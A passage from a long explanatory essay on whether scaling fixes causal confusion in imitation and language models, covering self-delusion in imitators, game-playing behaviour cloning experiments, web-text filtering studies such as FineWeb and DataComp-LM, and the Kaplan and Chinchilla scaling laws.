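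When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each one half the time. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because an opened box always held one in its data, but the true chance is one half. The model has treated its own guess as if it came from someone who knew the answer. To avoid this, it would have to treat its choice as an intervention, do(box 1), which carries no information about where the prize is.

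They also simulated five slot machines, one paying out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert whom the model imitated knew the best machine and chose it 60% of the time. A model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a bad machine in two of three 20-round runs, once choosing it 19 times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up choosing mostly the best machine in all three runs. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the mathematics behind them applies generally.

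The same thing can happen to language models, because their own words become part of the text they continue. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that can't tell who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who named an author usually knew who had written the paper, so the model continues confidently as if its wrong guess were correct.

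Ortega and colleagues point out that more data of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, even if the dataset contained every possible sequence, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped all of them. They add that the effect is negligible when the context already reveals what the expert knew, as when a model has the paper's title page in its context and doesn't need to guess.

### Can a network work out what is missing?

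Kirk and Krueger's readers raised several objections. One argued, in a comment titled *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, that the ice cream calculation doesn't let the model invent variables, even though deep networks do so all the time. A network could notice that shorts, sunscreen and ice cream go together and infer a common cause. Gregor Mendel similarly inferred that inherited factors existed without ever seeing a gene.

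The authors replied that a model trained on static data can imagine hidden variables but can't know which are right without labels or experiments. They noted that Mendel, unlike such a model, could run experiments.

This reply is too strong as a claim about prediction, because training directly rewards a model for inferring which place the data comes from. In the pooled data, answering 57.5% every time gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.682, while answering 77% for the sunny place and 38% for the cloudy one gives 0.602. Any clue in the surrounding text, such as a place name or a mention of sunglasses, lets the model achieve part of that reduction without a label.

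Experiments support this. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) found that models predicted significantly better in a new environment when given unlabelled examples from it as context. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) reports a similar gain in a toy problem. Giving the model an explicit environment label worked slightly better than giving it a set of examples, and the model needed more examples when the environments were hard to tell apart.

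The reply is stronger when applied to actions. A model that has inferred the weather could adjust for it, but the records can't confirm that the weather is the only common cause. In a related result, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* that the best way to correct a language model that relies on a shortcut depends on its training distribution, and that in general one can't work out this correction from the finished model and unlabelled text. Still, their practical method performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data without the shortcut, so an inexact correction can still be useful.

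### Does better compression remove shallow patterns?

Another reader argued that scale itself would remove the confusion. A model that predicts its data well is, in effect, a compressed description of that data. Accidental correlations describe the world inefficiently, so as models compress better, they should discard these correlations and keep the causal structure that explains them. Kirk and Krueger had considered a similar idea, which they called speculative but didn't dismiss.

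The objection works for the brake light, because the pedestrian rule predicts better. It fails for the three coin models in the previous section, which give the same probabilities to every set of records. A preference for simplicity might lead a network to choose one of them, but the simplest explanation could still be false.

A third reader suggested that a model could learn both correlations and causes, and use whichever fits the context. It could treat shorts as a sign of ice cream in a diary, and as useless for selling ice cream in a marketing report. This is probably the best of these replies for language models, since the web contains both kinds of passage and a model lowers its loss by handling each correctly.

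### Can fine-tuning repair the rest?

One reader asked why a model confused about causes wouldn't learn from its early failures and stop being confused. The authors answered that more training with the same objective might only teach it the correlations of the new setting, which would stop holding when the setting changed again. They agreed that training a model on the results of its own actions would be better, but left open whether it would be enough. They also worried that a model's actions could change a situation faster than anyone could retrain it.

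Douglas and colleagues show how training on a model's own actions can help. In one of their games, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and everything else loses. If the training data come from players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win. Two thirds of all winners started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners will usually do the same, even though it would always win if it started with a diamond.

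If we repeatedly retrain the model on its own games, each time having it imitate the winners, its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting with finitely many states and a clear win or loss, this repeated retraining also removes the "Maxwell" type of delusion. They note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, also trains a model on its own outputs. Step 1 of Kirk and Krueger's argument therefore leaves out a part of modern training that addresses one source of confusion.

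But fine-tuning can create new confusions. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The form of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. The researchers built an automated search for such failures and found them in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, they traced many failures to accidental patterns in the fine-tuning examples. Reinforcement learning did not easily remove these failures. Because the search looks for prompts that cause trouble, its results don't show how often ordinary users encounter such failures.

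The higher-end models were not consistently less prone to these behaviors. Within the Claude 4.5 family, 9% of the search's final prompts led Opus to wrongly contradict the user, compared with 52% for the smaller Haiku. But Opus wrote unnecessary code for 32% of the prompts, and Haiku for 28%.

Fine-tuning models not to rely on misleading patterns seems to generalise to some extent. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 such patterns to test 15 models that answer questions about images, and found that the patterns often misled even the best models of the time. Training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models hadn't seen, but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

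Human corrections can also help, if the model receives the right inputs. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) let an operator take over from a robot and trained a small module to add corrections to the robot's main model. If the main model proposes moving 5 mm and the operator moves 3 mm, the module should learn to add −2 mm. But if the module also receives the proposed 5 mm as an input, it can cancel that number and produce the operator's 3 mm from scratch, without using what the main model has learned. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction is then equivalent to learning the operator's action from scratch, however much data there is. When they withheld the proposed action from the module, two hours of human data raised the success rate at plugging a connector into a socket from 10% to 53.3%. They still call causal confusion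 "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

### A direct test of scale

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested whether larger models and more data reduce this confusion. They collected over 8,300 hours of people playing more than 40 video games and trained models to predict each player's key presses and mouse movements from the screen and the player's earlier actions. Such a model can easily learn to repeat the player's earlier actions and ignore the screen. This predicts well because, at 20 frames a second, a player who is holding a key now will almost certainly be holding it in the next frame.

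They began with a toy version of the braking problem. A small network receives five inputs: whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on a moment ago, and three random numbers. The expert brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Obstacles last for several frames, so the previous braking is a good but misleading clue. The measure of causality is

c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

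A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.3 in the second scores about 1.1, and a perfect network scores infinity. Every network with nonlinear layers approached the right rule, and deeper networks did so faster. A linear model made no progress, although a linear rule can solve the problem. This is odd, because a linear model trained with the usual cross-entropy loss has no suboptimal local minimum to get stuck in. The toy result is probably better evidence about how quickly training finds the cause than about whether training can find it.

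For the games they trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Each size was trained on 6%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 7,000 hours of play, or 500 million frames. Nobody can list the true causes of every key press, so they measured how much each model relied on the screen. They replaced some frames with frames from another scene in the same game, left the record of earlier actions alone, and calculated how far the model's predictions moved:

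score = Σ KL(prediction with original frames, prediction with swapped frames)

KL divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. If swapping the frames changes the predicted chance of a jump from 90% to 50%, the divergence is 0.37. A copycat that ignores the screen still predicts 90%, so its divergence is zero.

The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, of about 30 million frames. Yue and colleagues conclude that scaling both may be a practical solution to causal confusion in imitation. This is evidence against the idea that models trained to imitate a fixed dataset are equally confused about causes at every size.

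This evidence has limits. The paper claims an improvement only for "some types of causal reasoning", and its largest model is less than a hundredth of the size of GPT-3. The dataset also wasn't purely passive. When an early model got stuck in a game, a person took over and steered it back, and these corrections were added to the training data. They made up less than 1% of it, but they show what to do in the situations that a model's own mistakes create.

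Size and depth are also hard to separate, because the 600-million-parameter model has the fewest layers:

| Parameters | Layers | Seconds per lap, driving game | Hits scored minus hits taken, shooting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 20 | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 9 | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 37 | 37 |

The two deepest models had the fastest laps, while the two largest did best at shooting. Each result is an average of only three runs, so these differences may be due to chance. The design of the network also mattered. On their project page, Yue and colleagues credit scale even without special changes to the architecture, but their paper reports severe confusion when they left out a component that turns the main network's output into key presses. All four models included this component, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

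The score measures how much a model relies on the screen, but not whether it relies on the right part of it. A model that braked whenever it saw a dashboard light would score well, because the light is part of the image. Scores also kept rising after models had begun to overfit and their predictions for new play were getting worse. At some points in training, a model trained on 30 million frames scored higher than the same model trained on 500 million. The trend with data appears when one compares each model at its lowest test loss.

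Finally, the obstacle is visible in the toy problem, and a game's screen usually shows why a player pressed a key. Both are versions of the braking problem, where relying on the true cause gives lower error. Testing whether larger models do any better on the ice cream problem would require a player who acts on something the model never receives, such as the sound of footsteps behind a door.

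## What scraped web text lacks, and what filtering changes

A language model depends on what people put on the web and which parts of it developers keep. Critics complain that bulk collections of this text cover some people and subjects heavily and others hardly at all. They also object that collections of any size contain only words, without the things the words refer to. Developers have mostly responded by filtering, which changes the data but not the training method.

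### From a crawl to a corpus

Since 2007, Common Crawl has published snapshots of the web made by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extracted the text of all the snapshots from before 2023, which came to 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents. Few text collections are less selective, and developers normally filter such text before training on it.

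Many companies keep their filtering secret. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, documented theirs, which started from 96 snapshots:

| Step | What it does | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction and base filtering | Pulls the text out of each page, then drops adult sites, non-English text and very repetitive pages | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication | Removes near-copies within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
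| Further rules | Drop debris such as cookie notices and placeholder text | 15 trillion |
| Educational filter | Keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational | 1.3 trillion |

Many of these choices are rough. Another rule drops any page containing a curly bracket, which removes a lot of program code. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that lowering the last collection's required educational score from 3 to 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion.

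To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues broke each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computed 112 short numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as copies if all eight fingerprints agree in any group. If s is the share of their sequences that two pages have in common, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 5% for pages that share half their sequences, 77% for those that share three quarters and 99% for those that share 85%.

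Removing more copies did not always help. When Penedo and colleagues removed copies across all the snapshots, working backwards from the newest, they lost about 90% of the text in the oldest ones. For one 2013 snapshot, they trained one model on the text they had kept and another on the text they had thrown away, and the second model did better. The kept text had more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online for years and reappear in later snapshots, so their older copies were removed.

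### Size, diversity and meaning

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), is the best-known critique of this kind of data. They use the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together according to how they occur in its training text, without reference to what they mean.

Bender and colleagues argue that a larger collection need not be more diverse, because each step in making it favours people who are already well represented. Young people and residents of rich countries write more of the web. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. OpenAI then filtered GPT-3's data partly by similarity to those pages. Another widely used collection, C4, drops every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them related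 to sex. That removes pornography, but also pages where gay and transgender people use some of those words about themselves. Bender and colleagues recommend choosing what to include, and collecting only as much data as the budget allows for documenting.

They argue separately that a language model has no access to meaning, because a language pairs forms with meanings and the model's training data are "only form". They point out that models had done well on comprehension tests by exploiting superficial cues, and did worse once researchers removed the cues.

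Filtering can't address this second argument, since even a perfectly balanced dataset would still consist of words. But the argument also depends on the premise that patterns among words carry too little information about the world for a model to recover any of what the words mean. The 2021 test results show that the models of the time took shortcuts, which doesn't establish that premise for every model.

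### What grew worse in larger collections

Researchers have measured the effects of size most directly in collections of captioned images. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compares two such collections from Common Crawl, with 400 million and 2 billion image-caption pairs. An automatic hate-speech detector flagged 0.298% of sampled captions from the smaller collection and 0.344% from the larger, an increase of about 15%.

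Size may not be the cause. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the larger collection also used a looser rule for how closely an image must match its caption. Their result shows that this expansion made the data worse, but a different expansion might not have.

The effects on trained models were mixed. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested 14 models on photographs of faces. With more training data, the models became less likely to label a person as an ape, but the larger models became more likely to label one as a criminal. In the larger models, the probability of "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, while in the smaller models it fell by 20% and 47%, so scale did not reliably reduce this bias. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language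 AI*, found that models trained on larger datasets also reproduce subtler biases about faces, in a pattern closer to that of humans.

Filtering seems to leave some of these problems in place. *DataComp* (2023), an image project that preceded *DataComp-LM*, reports that on one test a model trained on filtered data labelled 20.7% of Black men and 19.3% of East Asian men as female. The project had blurred the faces in its training images, which may account for some of those errors. Its models gave human faces at most a 0.1% chance of being non-human.

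### Ten times the examples for each step

Even harmless data can be too thin. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of images and captions, then tested 34 models on those concepts. Performance followed the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Suppose b, the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in examples, is 10 percentage points. A model that recognises a bird 40% of the time after 1,000 examples would need 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. Over two thirds of the concepts were very rare in the data, and different collections mostly lacked the same ones. On a test of 290 rare concepts, including the wormsnake and eggnog, models scored up to 20 points lower than on a standard image recognition test.

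Udandarao and colleagues conclude that models' apparent generalisation to new concepts was largely due to having seen those concepts in training. Their evidence is observational, because it compares common concepts with rare ones, which might also be harder to recognise. They found the same trend in models trained on artificial images, where concept frequencies differed from those on the web, and after removing the training images most similar to the tests. Both checks make the result more convincing, but neither varies the frequency of one concept while keeping the rest the same.

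The larger models also had a smaller gap on rare concepts. The models tested were image models, and most were small by current standards. The formula doesn't show how many examples a language model needs when it can read a description of a wormsnake and combine it with what it has learned about other snakes.

### Smaller collections that work better

Li and colleagues tested whether throwing away most of the text makes a model worse. They kept the model's size and the number of training tokens fixed and changed only the dataset. They scored each model on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

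The most effective filter was a simple classifier. Developers train such a classifier to distinguish a small trusted collection from the bulk of the crawl, use it to score every page, and keep the top fraction (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2025). A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting text scored 30.2, compared with 27.5 when trained on text filtered only by rules and deduplication.

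The choice of trusted examples greatly affected the score. With a model about five times larger, the score was 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they combined answers to instructions with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. People's judgments of quality were of little use in picking good training data. Adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources to the best filtered web text lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9.

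The final dataset had 3.8 trillion tokens, under 2% of the pool. Li and colleagues added code and mathematics and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2% but used 6.6 times as much computation in training. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models on 172 billion tokens and found that those trained on filtered text did better on eight common tests than those trained on a random sample.

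"Better" here means better on particular tests. Penedo and colleagues report large gains from their educational text on exams of knowledge and reasoning. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that models trained on this text scored higher on MMLU than models trained on Li and colleagues' dataset, but lower on two tests of common sense. But in Li and colleagues' own comparison, with 280 billion training tokens each, the model trained on their dataset scored 50.8% on MMLU and the one trained on the educational text scored 37.3%.

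Filters can also favour leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025) found that Li and colleagues' classifier ranks such questions very highly. If the classifier keeps the top 5% of pages, and these include all the leaked questions, each question's share of the training data becomes 20 times larger. Li and colleagues had tested for leaks by deleting the MMLU questions they could find in their data and retraining the model. Its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so exact copies don't explain their result, although the search could have missed paraphrases.

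### With enough computing, the junk helps

Those experiments compare datasets using a fixed, fairly small amount of computation. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which dataset is best when computation is unlimited. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on each, repeating the data as often as was useful.

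With the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, unfiltered text showed no sign of ever matching four of the five filtered versions. With models of at least 330 million parameters, unfiltered text eventually beat all five. This is more impressive because Mohri and colleagues measured prediction error on clean text, including educational text, which should favor the filtered data.

They then added junk documents. Large models lost little from documents made of random letters, and gained from real documents whose words were in random order. They attribute this to a large model's ability to keep good and bad text apart while still learning from the bad text which words go together. They expect false statements that look like good text to do real harm, but found few in a small check of Common Crawl. For astronomy questions, for instance, an average of 2.03 matching documents supported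 the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it.

By their projection, the full 240-trillion-token pool would beat a standard filtered version only in training runs of around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current runs. This projection extends far beyond the scale of the models they trained. For now, filtering is still the better use of limited compute.

### How much text is left

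Filtering also uses up the supply of web text faster. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the web holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens. Developers' training methods determine how soon that supply runs out.

A common rule for spending computation efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Together these give

tokens = √(20 × operations / 6)

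The largest current runs, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would then need about 41 trillion tokens. A run of 10²⁹ operations, expected by 2030 in one forecast, would need about 580 trillion, more than the whole estimated stock. Repeating text helps, though the returns diminish after about four passes. With four passes, the larger run would need 145 trillion different tokens, so on these assumptions unfiltered text would last until about 2030. But a filter as strict as Li and colleagues' would leave only 3 to 8 trillion tokens of the stock, and four passes over those would not provide enough text for even one of the largest current runs. Developers who train small models for longer than they would under the rule need even more text.

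This helps explain why so much training text now comes from other models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using a model to rephrase web pages of fairly good quality, which produced 2.1 trillion tokens. Its developers later noticed that their quality classifier had also given high scores to some translated advertisements and everyday chat. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes over 8 trillion tokens of machine-written text, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased from the web, for a model trained on 17 trillion tokens.

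### A concession, or a repair?

The need for filtering supports part of the critics' case. At the budgets developers have, the choice of text matters at least as much as the amount, so "just add more of the web" is poor advice. But the filter is itself a small fitted model, and the larger model still learns by predicting the next token. Developers can therefore largely correct poor average quality without abandoning the method, and Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that poor quality matters less as computation grows.

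However, Bender and colleagues wanted a different fix, in which developers would seek out people whom the web under-represents. Developers choose filters mainly by test scores, and a filter could raise those scores while removing even more of what these people write.

None of these experiments shows that filtering improves causal reasoning, because the scores average over many tasks and don't separate out questions about the effects of actions. The best classifier favoured explanations, which may have increased the share of text about why things happen. It may also have favoured text that resembles answers to test questions.

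The experiment with shuffled words is a reason not to use prediction error to settle the matter. "Smoking causes cancer" and "cancer causes smoking" contain the same words, so shuffling them removes any sign of which is the cause. Shuffled text still lowered the models' error.

Filters and models that rephrase existing pages also can't supply the results of experiments that nobody has run, but a filter can remove results that people have reported. A badly spelled complaint that a repair made the engine worse is a report of an intervention, and a classifier trained to prefer polished explanations might well discard it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models trained on text with the medical material deliberately filtered out scored close to chance on medical exams, and that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as computation increased.

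## Scaling laws and the argument that better prediction requires understanding

The case for scale has two parts. The first is the measured finding that a model's loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computation. The second is the argument that, because people write about a world of causes and effects, a model that keeps getting better at predicting their text must eventually learn how that world works.

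### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from pages that Reddit users had linked to. When model size was the only limit, the loss followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. This is a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by the same number, here 0.84. Ten times as much data multiplied the loss by 0.80, and ten times as much computation, well spent, by 0.89. The shape of the network hardly mattered. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers.

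As the models' loss fell on the kind of text they were trained on, it also fell on other kinds, such as books and Wikipedia, and the gap stayed roughly constant. This is mildly reassuring about how models handle new situations, but Kirk and Krueger expected trouble when predictions are acted on, and nobody was acting on them here.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to level off at a minimum set by variation in what people write. They suggested that the distance from this minimum would be more meaningful than the loss itself, and that a small decrease in this distance might mean a large gain in ability.

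### A floor and two shortfalls

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which was 1.030 in the example of the kettle. The second term is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text.

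Hoffmann and colleagues also disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to divide extra computation between model size and data. Given ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same computation as an existing model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

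The advice was sound, but the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

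L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it gives these values for a model of Chinchilla's size and for larger ones:

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.9290 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0324 | 1.9311 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

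The model in the last row uses a hundred times as much computation as the one in the first, and its loss is 0.088, or 4.4%, lower. The percentage is small because 92% of Chinchilla's loss is the floor. The part above the floor falls by 56%. A drop of 0.088 also means that the model gives the actual next token a probability about 9% higher on average. These gains multiply, so the larger model gives a passage of 100 tokens a probability more than 6,000 times as high. The next hundredfold increase in computation would lower the loss by only 0.039.

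The floor is the level at which the fitted curve flattens out, and nobody has observed it directly. The correction raised it from 1.69 to 1.82, which reduced Chinchilla's estimated distance above it from 0.23 to 0.16. So the amount that remains to be learned, which matters most to this dispute, is much less certain than the loss of any particular model.

### What the newer fits add

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters works. The best ratio changes with computation only if α and β differ, and they are nearly equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately use far more, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

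The formula itself is less well established. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement that combines features of the two earlier laws. When fitted to a restricted set of training runs, the new formula had errors about a sixth as large as the older one's on the most distant predictions. When fitted to the full set, the two were about equally accurate on those predictions. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) suggests dropping the formula and fitting a small neural network to the measured losses.

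Researchers have also made some progress in explaining why the curves exist. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast loss falls with more data from two measurements of the text: how much each extra token of context helps in guessing the next one, and how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. The predictions matched small models trained on two small datasets. The blog post *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) similarly attributes the laws to the data, which contain ever rarer patterns for a model to find. If this is right, a smooth curve shows that the model is still finding patterns, but not whether those patterns are causal.

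### From prediction to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses a detective novel to illustrate the argument that better prediction requires understanding. The novel has a complicated plot with many characters and clues, and on the last page the detective says "the murderer is", followed by a name. Sutskever argues that a model must have understood the story to predict that name well.

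*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern Branwen published after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, develops the argument in most detail. It follows a model through training, measuring the loss in bits per character. (A bit is 0.693 of the units used so far.) Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers the loss to about 5, and learning words lowers it to 3 or 4. Once the model has learned which words go together, the loss is about 2 and its sentences start to make sense.

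After that, progress is slow and the remaining errors are subtler. A model that can't match pronouns to names will write "he" for Janelle half the time. Getting the pronoun right saves one bit in a 73-character sentence, or 0.014 bits per character. Errors such as confusing the living with the dead, or predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, add even less to the average loss. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that the gap between models and people must consist of errors like these, since models have already learned the easy patterns. He concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction."

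He also explains why a network might find the general rule instead of memorising. A table of sums is easy to learn and works well on a small dataset, but the web contains more sums than any table could hold. With enough data, a rule for addition predicts better and takes less space. Marcus's objection about outliers can also support this argument, because if only real generalisation can handle rare cases, then a model that handles them must be generalising.

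Branwen draws the strong scaling hypothesis from this argument. The hypothesis is that, given an architecture that can grow, developers need only train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict all that data. The argument alone had never convinced him, because it implies only that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent. Reaching that loss might take more text than exists, or a model might use all its capacity on surface detail. GPT-3 persuaded him because it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

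The essay's claim that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss is wrong because it compares a figure in bits with one in natural units. In the same units, the loss fell by a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73. Correcting the error strengthens the essay's argument, since a smaller improvement in prediction came with the same change in behaviour.

### Sutton's lesson, and his doubts about its use

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that 70 years of AI research favour "general methods that leverage computation". In his account, researchers keep building in what they know about a problem, which helps at first, but then computation gets cheaper and a general method overtakes theirs. This history is a reason to expect that, if a large enough network can learn causes from text, building in causal machinery by hand, as Pearl wants to do, won't be quicker.

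Many people cite the essay to support scaling up language models. But in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said it was an open question whether language models are an example of his lesson. He argued that they use enormous amounts of computation but also put human knowledge into a machine. He expects them to run out of such knowledge and be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

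Sutton's deeper objection is that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel replied that a model could start from human text and then learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this could work in principle, but said it has always gone badly in practice because researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

Sutton is right that language models are trained to predict what people say, but he separates this too sharply from predicting what happens, since some of what people say is reports of experiments. The best predictor of text would be one that models the people who write it, including their mistakes. If most writers credit a useless remedy with curing colds, a model lowers its loss by predicting that they will say so. It may also learn that the remedy doesn't work, because it has to predict medical journals too, but the training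 objective doesn't identify the journals as more reliable.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the detective novel has six equally likely suspects and 140,000 tokens. A model that guesses among the suspects has a loss of 1.79 on the murderer's name, compared with 0 for a model that has solved the case. Averaged over the book, solving the case lowers the loss by 0.000013 per token. That is about 1/7,000 of the reduction from making both Chinchilla and its dataset ten times as large. Training does make a big correction at that one word, but such words are rare.

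A model can also get the name right without following the clues. Its training data may include a review that gives away the ending, or it may have learned that the murderer is seldom the first person the police arrest. So a model would have to follow the clues to predict every novel perfectly, including new ones, but not to reach a low average loss.

Kaplan and colleagues report 4.3 characters per token for their data. At that rate, Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 is 0.66 bits per character, slightly better than Branwen's figure for people, though the comparison is rough because the texts and tokens differ. Chinchilla still got almost a third of the questions on MMLU wrong. A model can match people on average while reasoning worse than they do, if it is much better at recalling names, dates and standard phrases. Branwen set a stricter condition, that the model predict every string as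 well as a person does, which an average loss can't establish.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest how the average loss could fall smoothly even if a network learns separate skills. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the piece ranked k is needed with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.35. After the network has learned the first n pieces, the loss from the unlearned pieces is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.35, which is close to the fitted law. Halving that loss means learning about seven times as many pieces. On this account, the network will eventually learn even a rarely needed piece of causal reasoning, but a developer who watches only the loss won't know when.

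The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* describes an extreme case in which most of the abilities people care about depend on a final reduction in loss that is too small to measure. Scaling could then work in principle but be useless in practice. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* argues, more hopefully, that tiny improvements could be disproportionately valuable, because the few tokens a model still gets wrong may be the ones that matter.

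Gopher and Chinchilla support the hopeful view that lower loss brings better performance, at least on exams. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%, and Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. But no one could have used the formula to predict whether the gain would be one point, seven or twenty. In Fortune (2025), Gary Marcus recalls raising this problem in 2022, when he questioned what the measures that had scaled really captured. The original scaling paper had also left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks.

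Researchers fit curves to test scores, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the usual S-shaped formula must be fitted separately for each task. A neural network trained to forecast scores did better across new datasets and model families. Forecasting is even harder if abilities appear suddenly, as some researchers claim.

### Can scaling buy scientific reliability?

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, accept the scaling laws and argue that they doom the enterprise. Both work on computer simulation, where researchers routinely ask what it costs to make an error ten times smaller. With the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, the error falls as 1/N^0.5, so the answer is 100 times the resources. Many scientists already consider that expensive. For language models, Coveney and Succi take a generous exponent of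 0.1:

10^(1/0.1) = 10¹⁰

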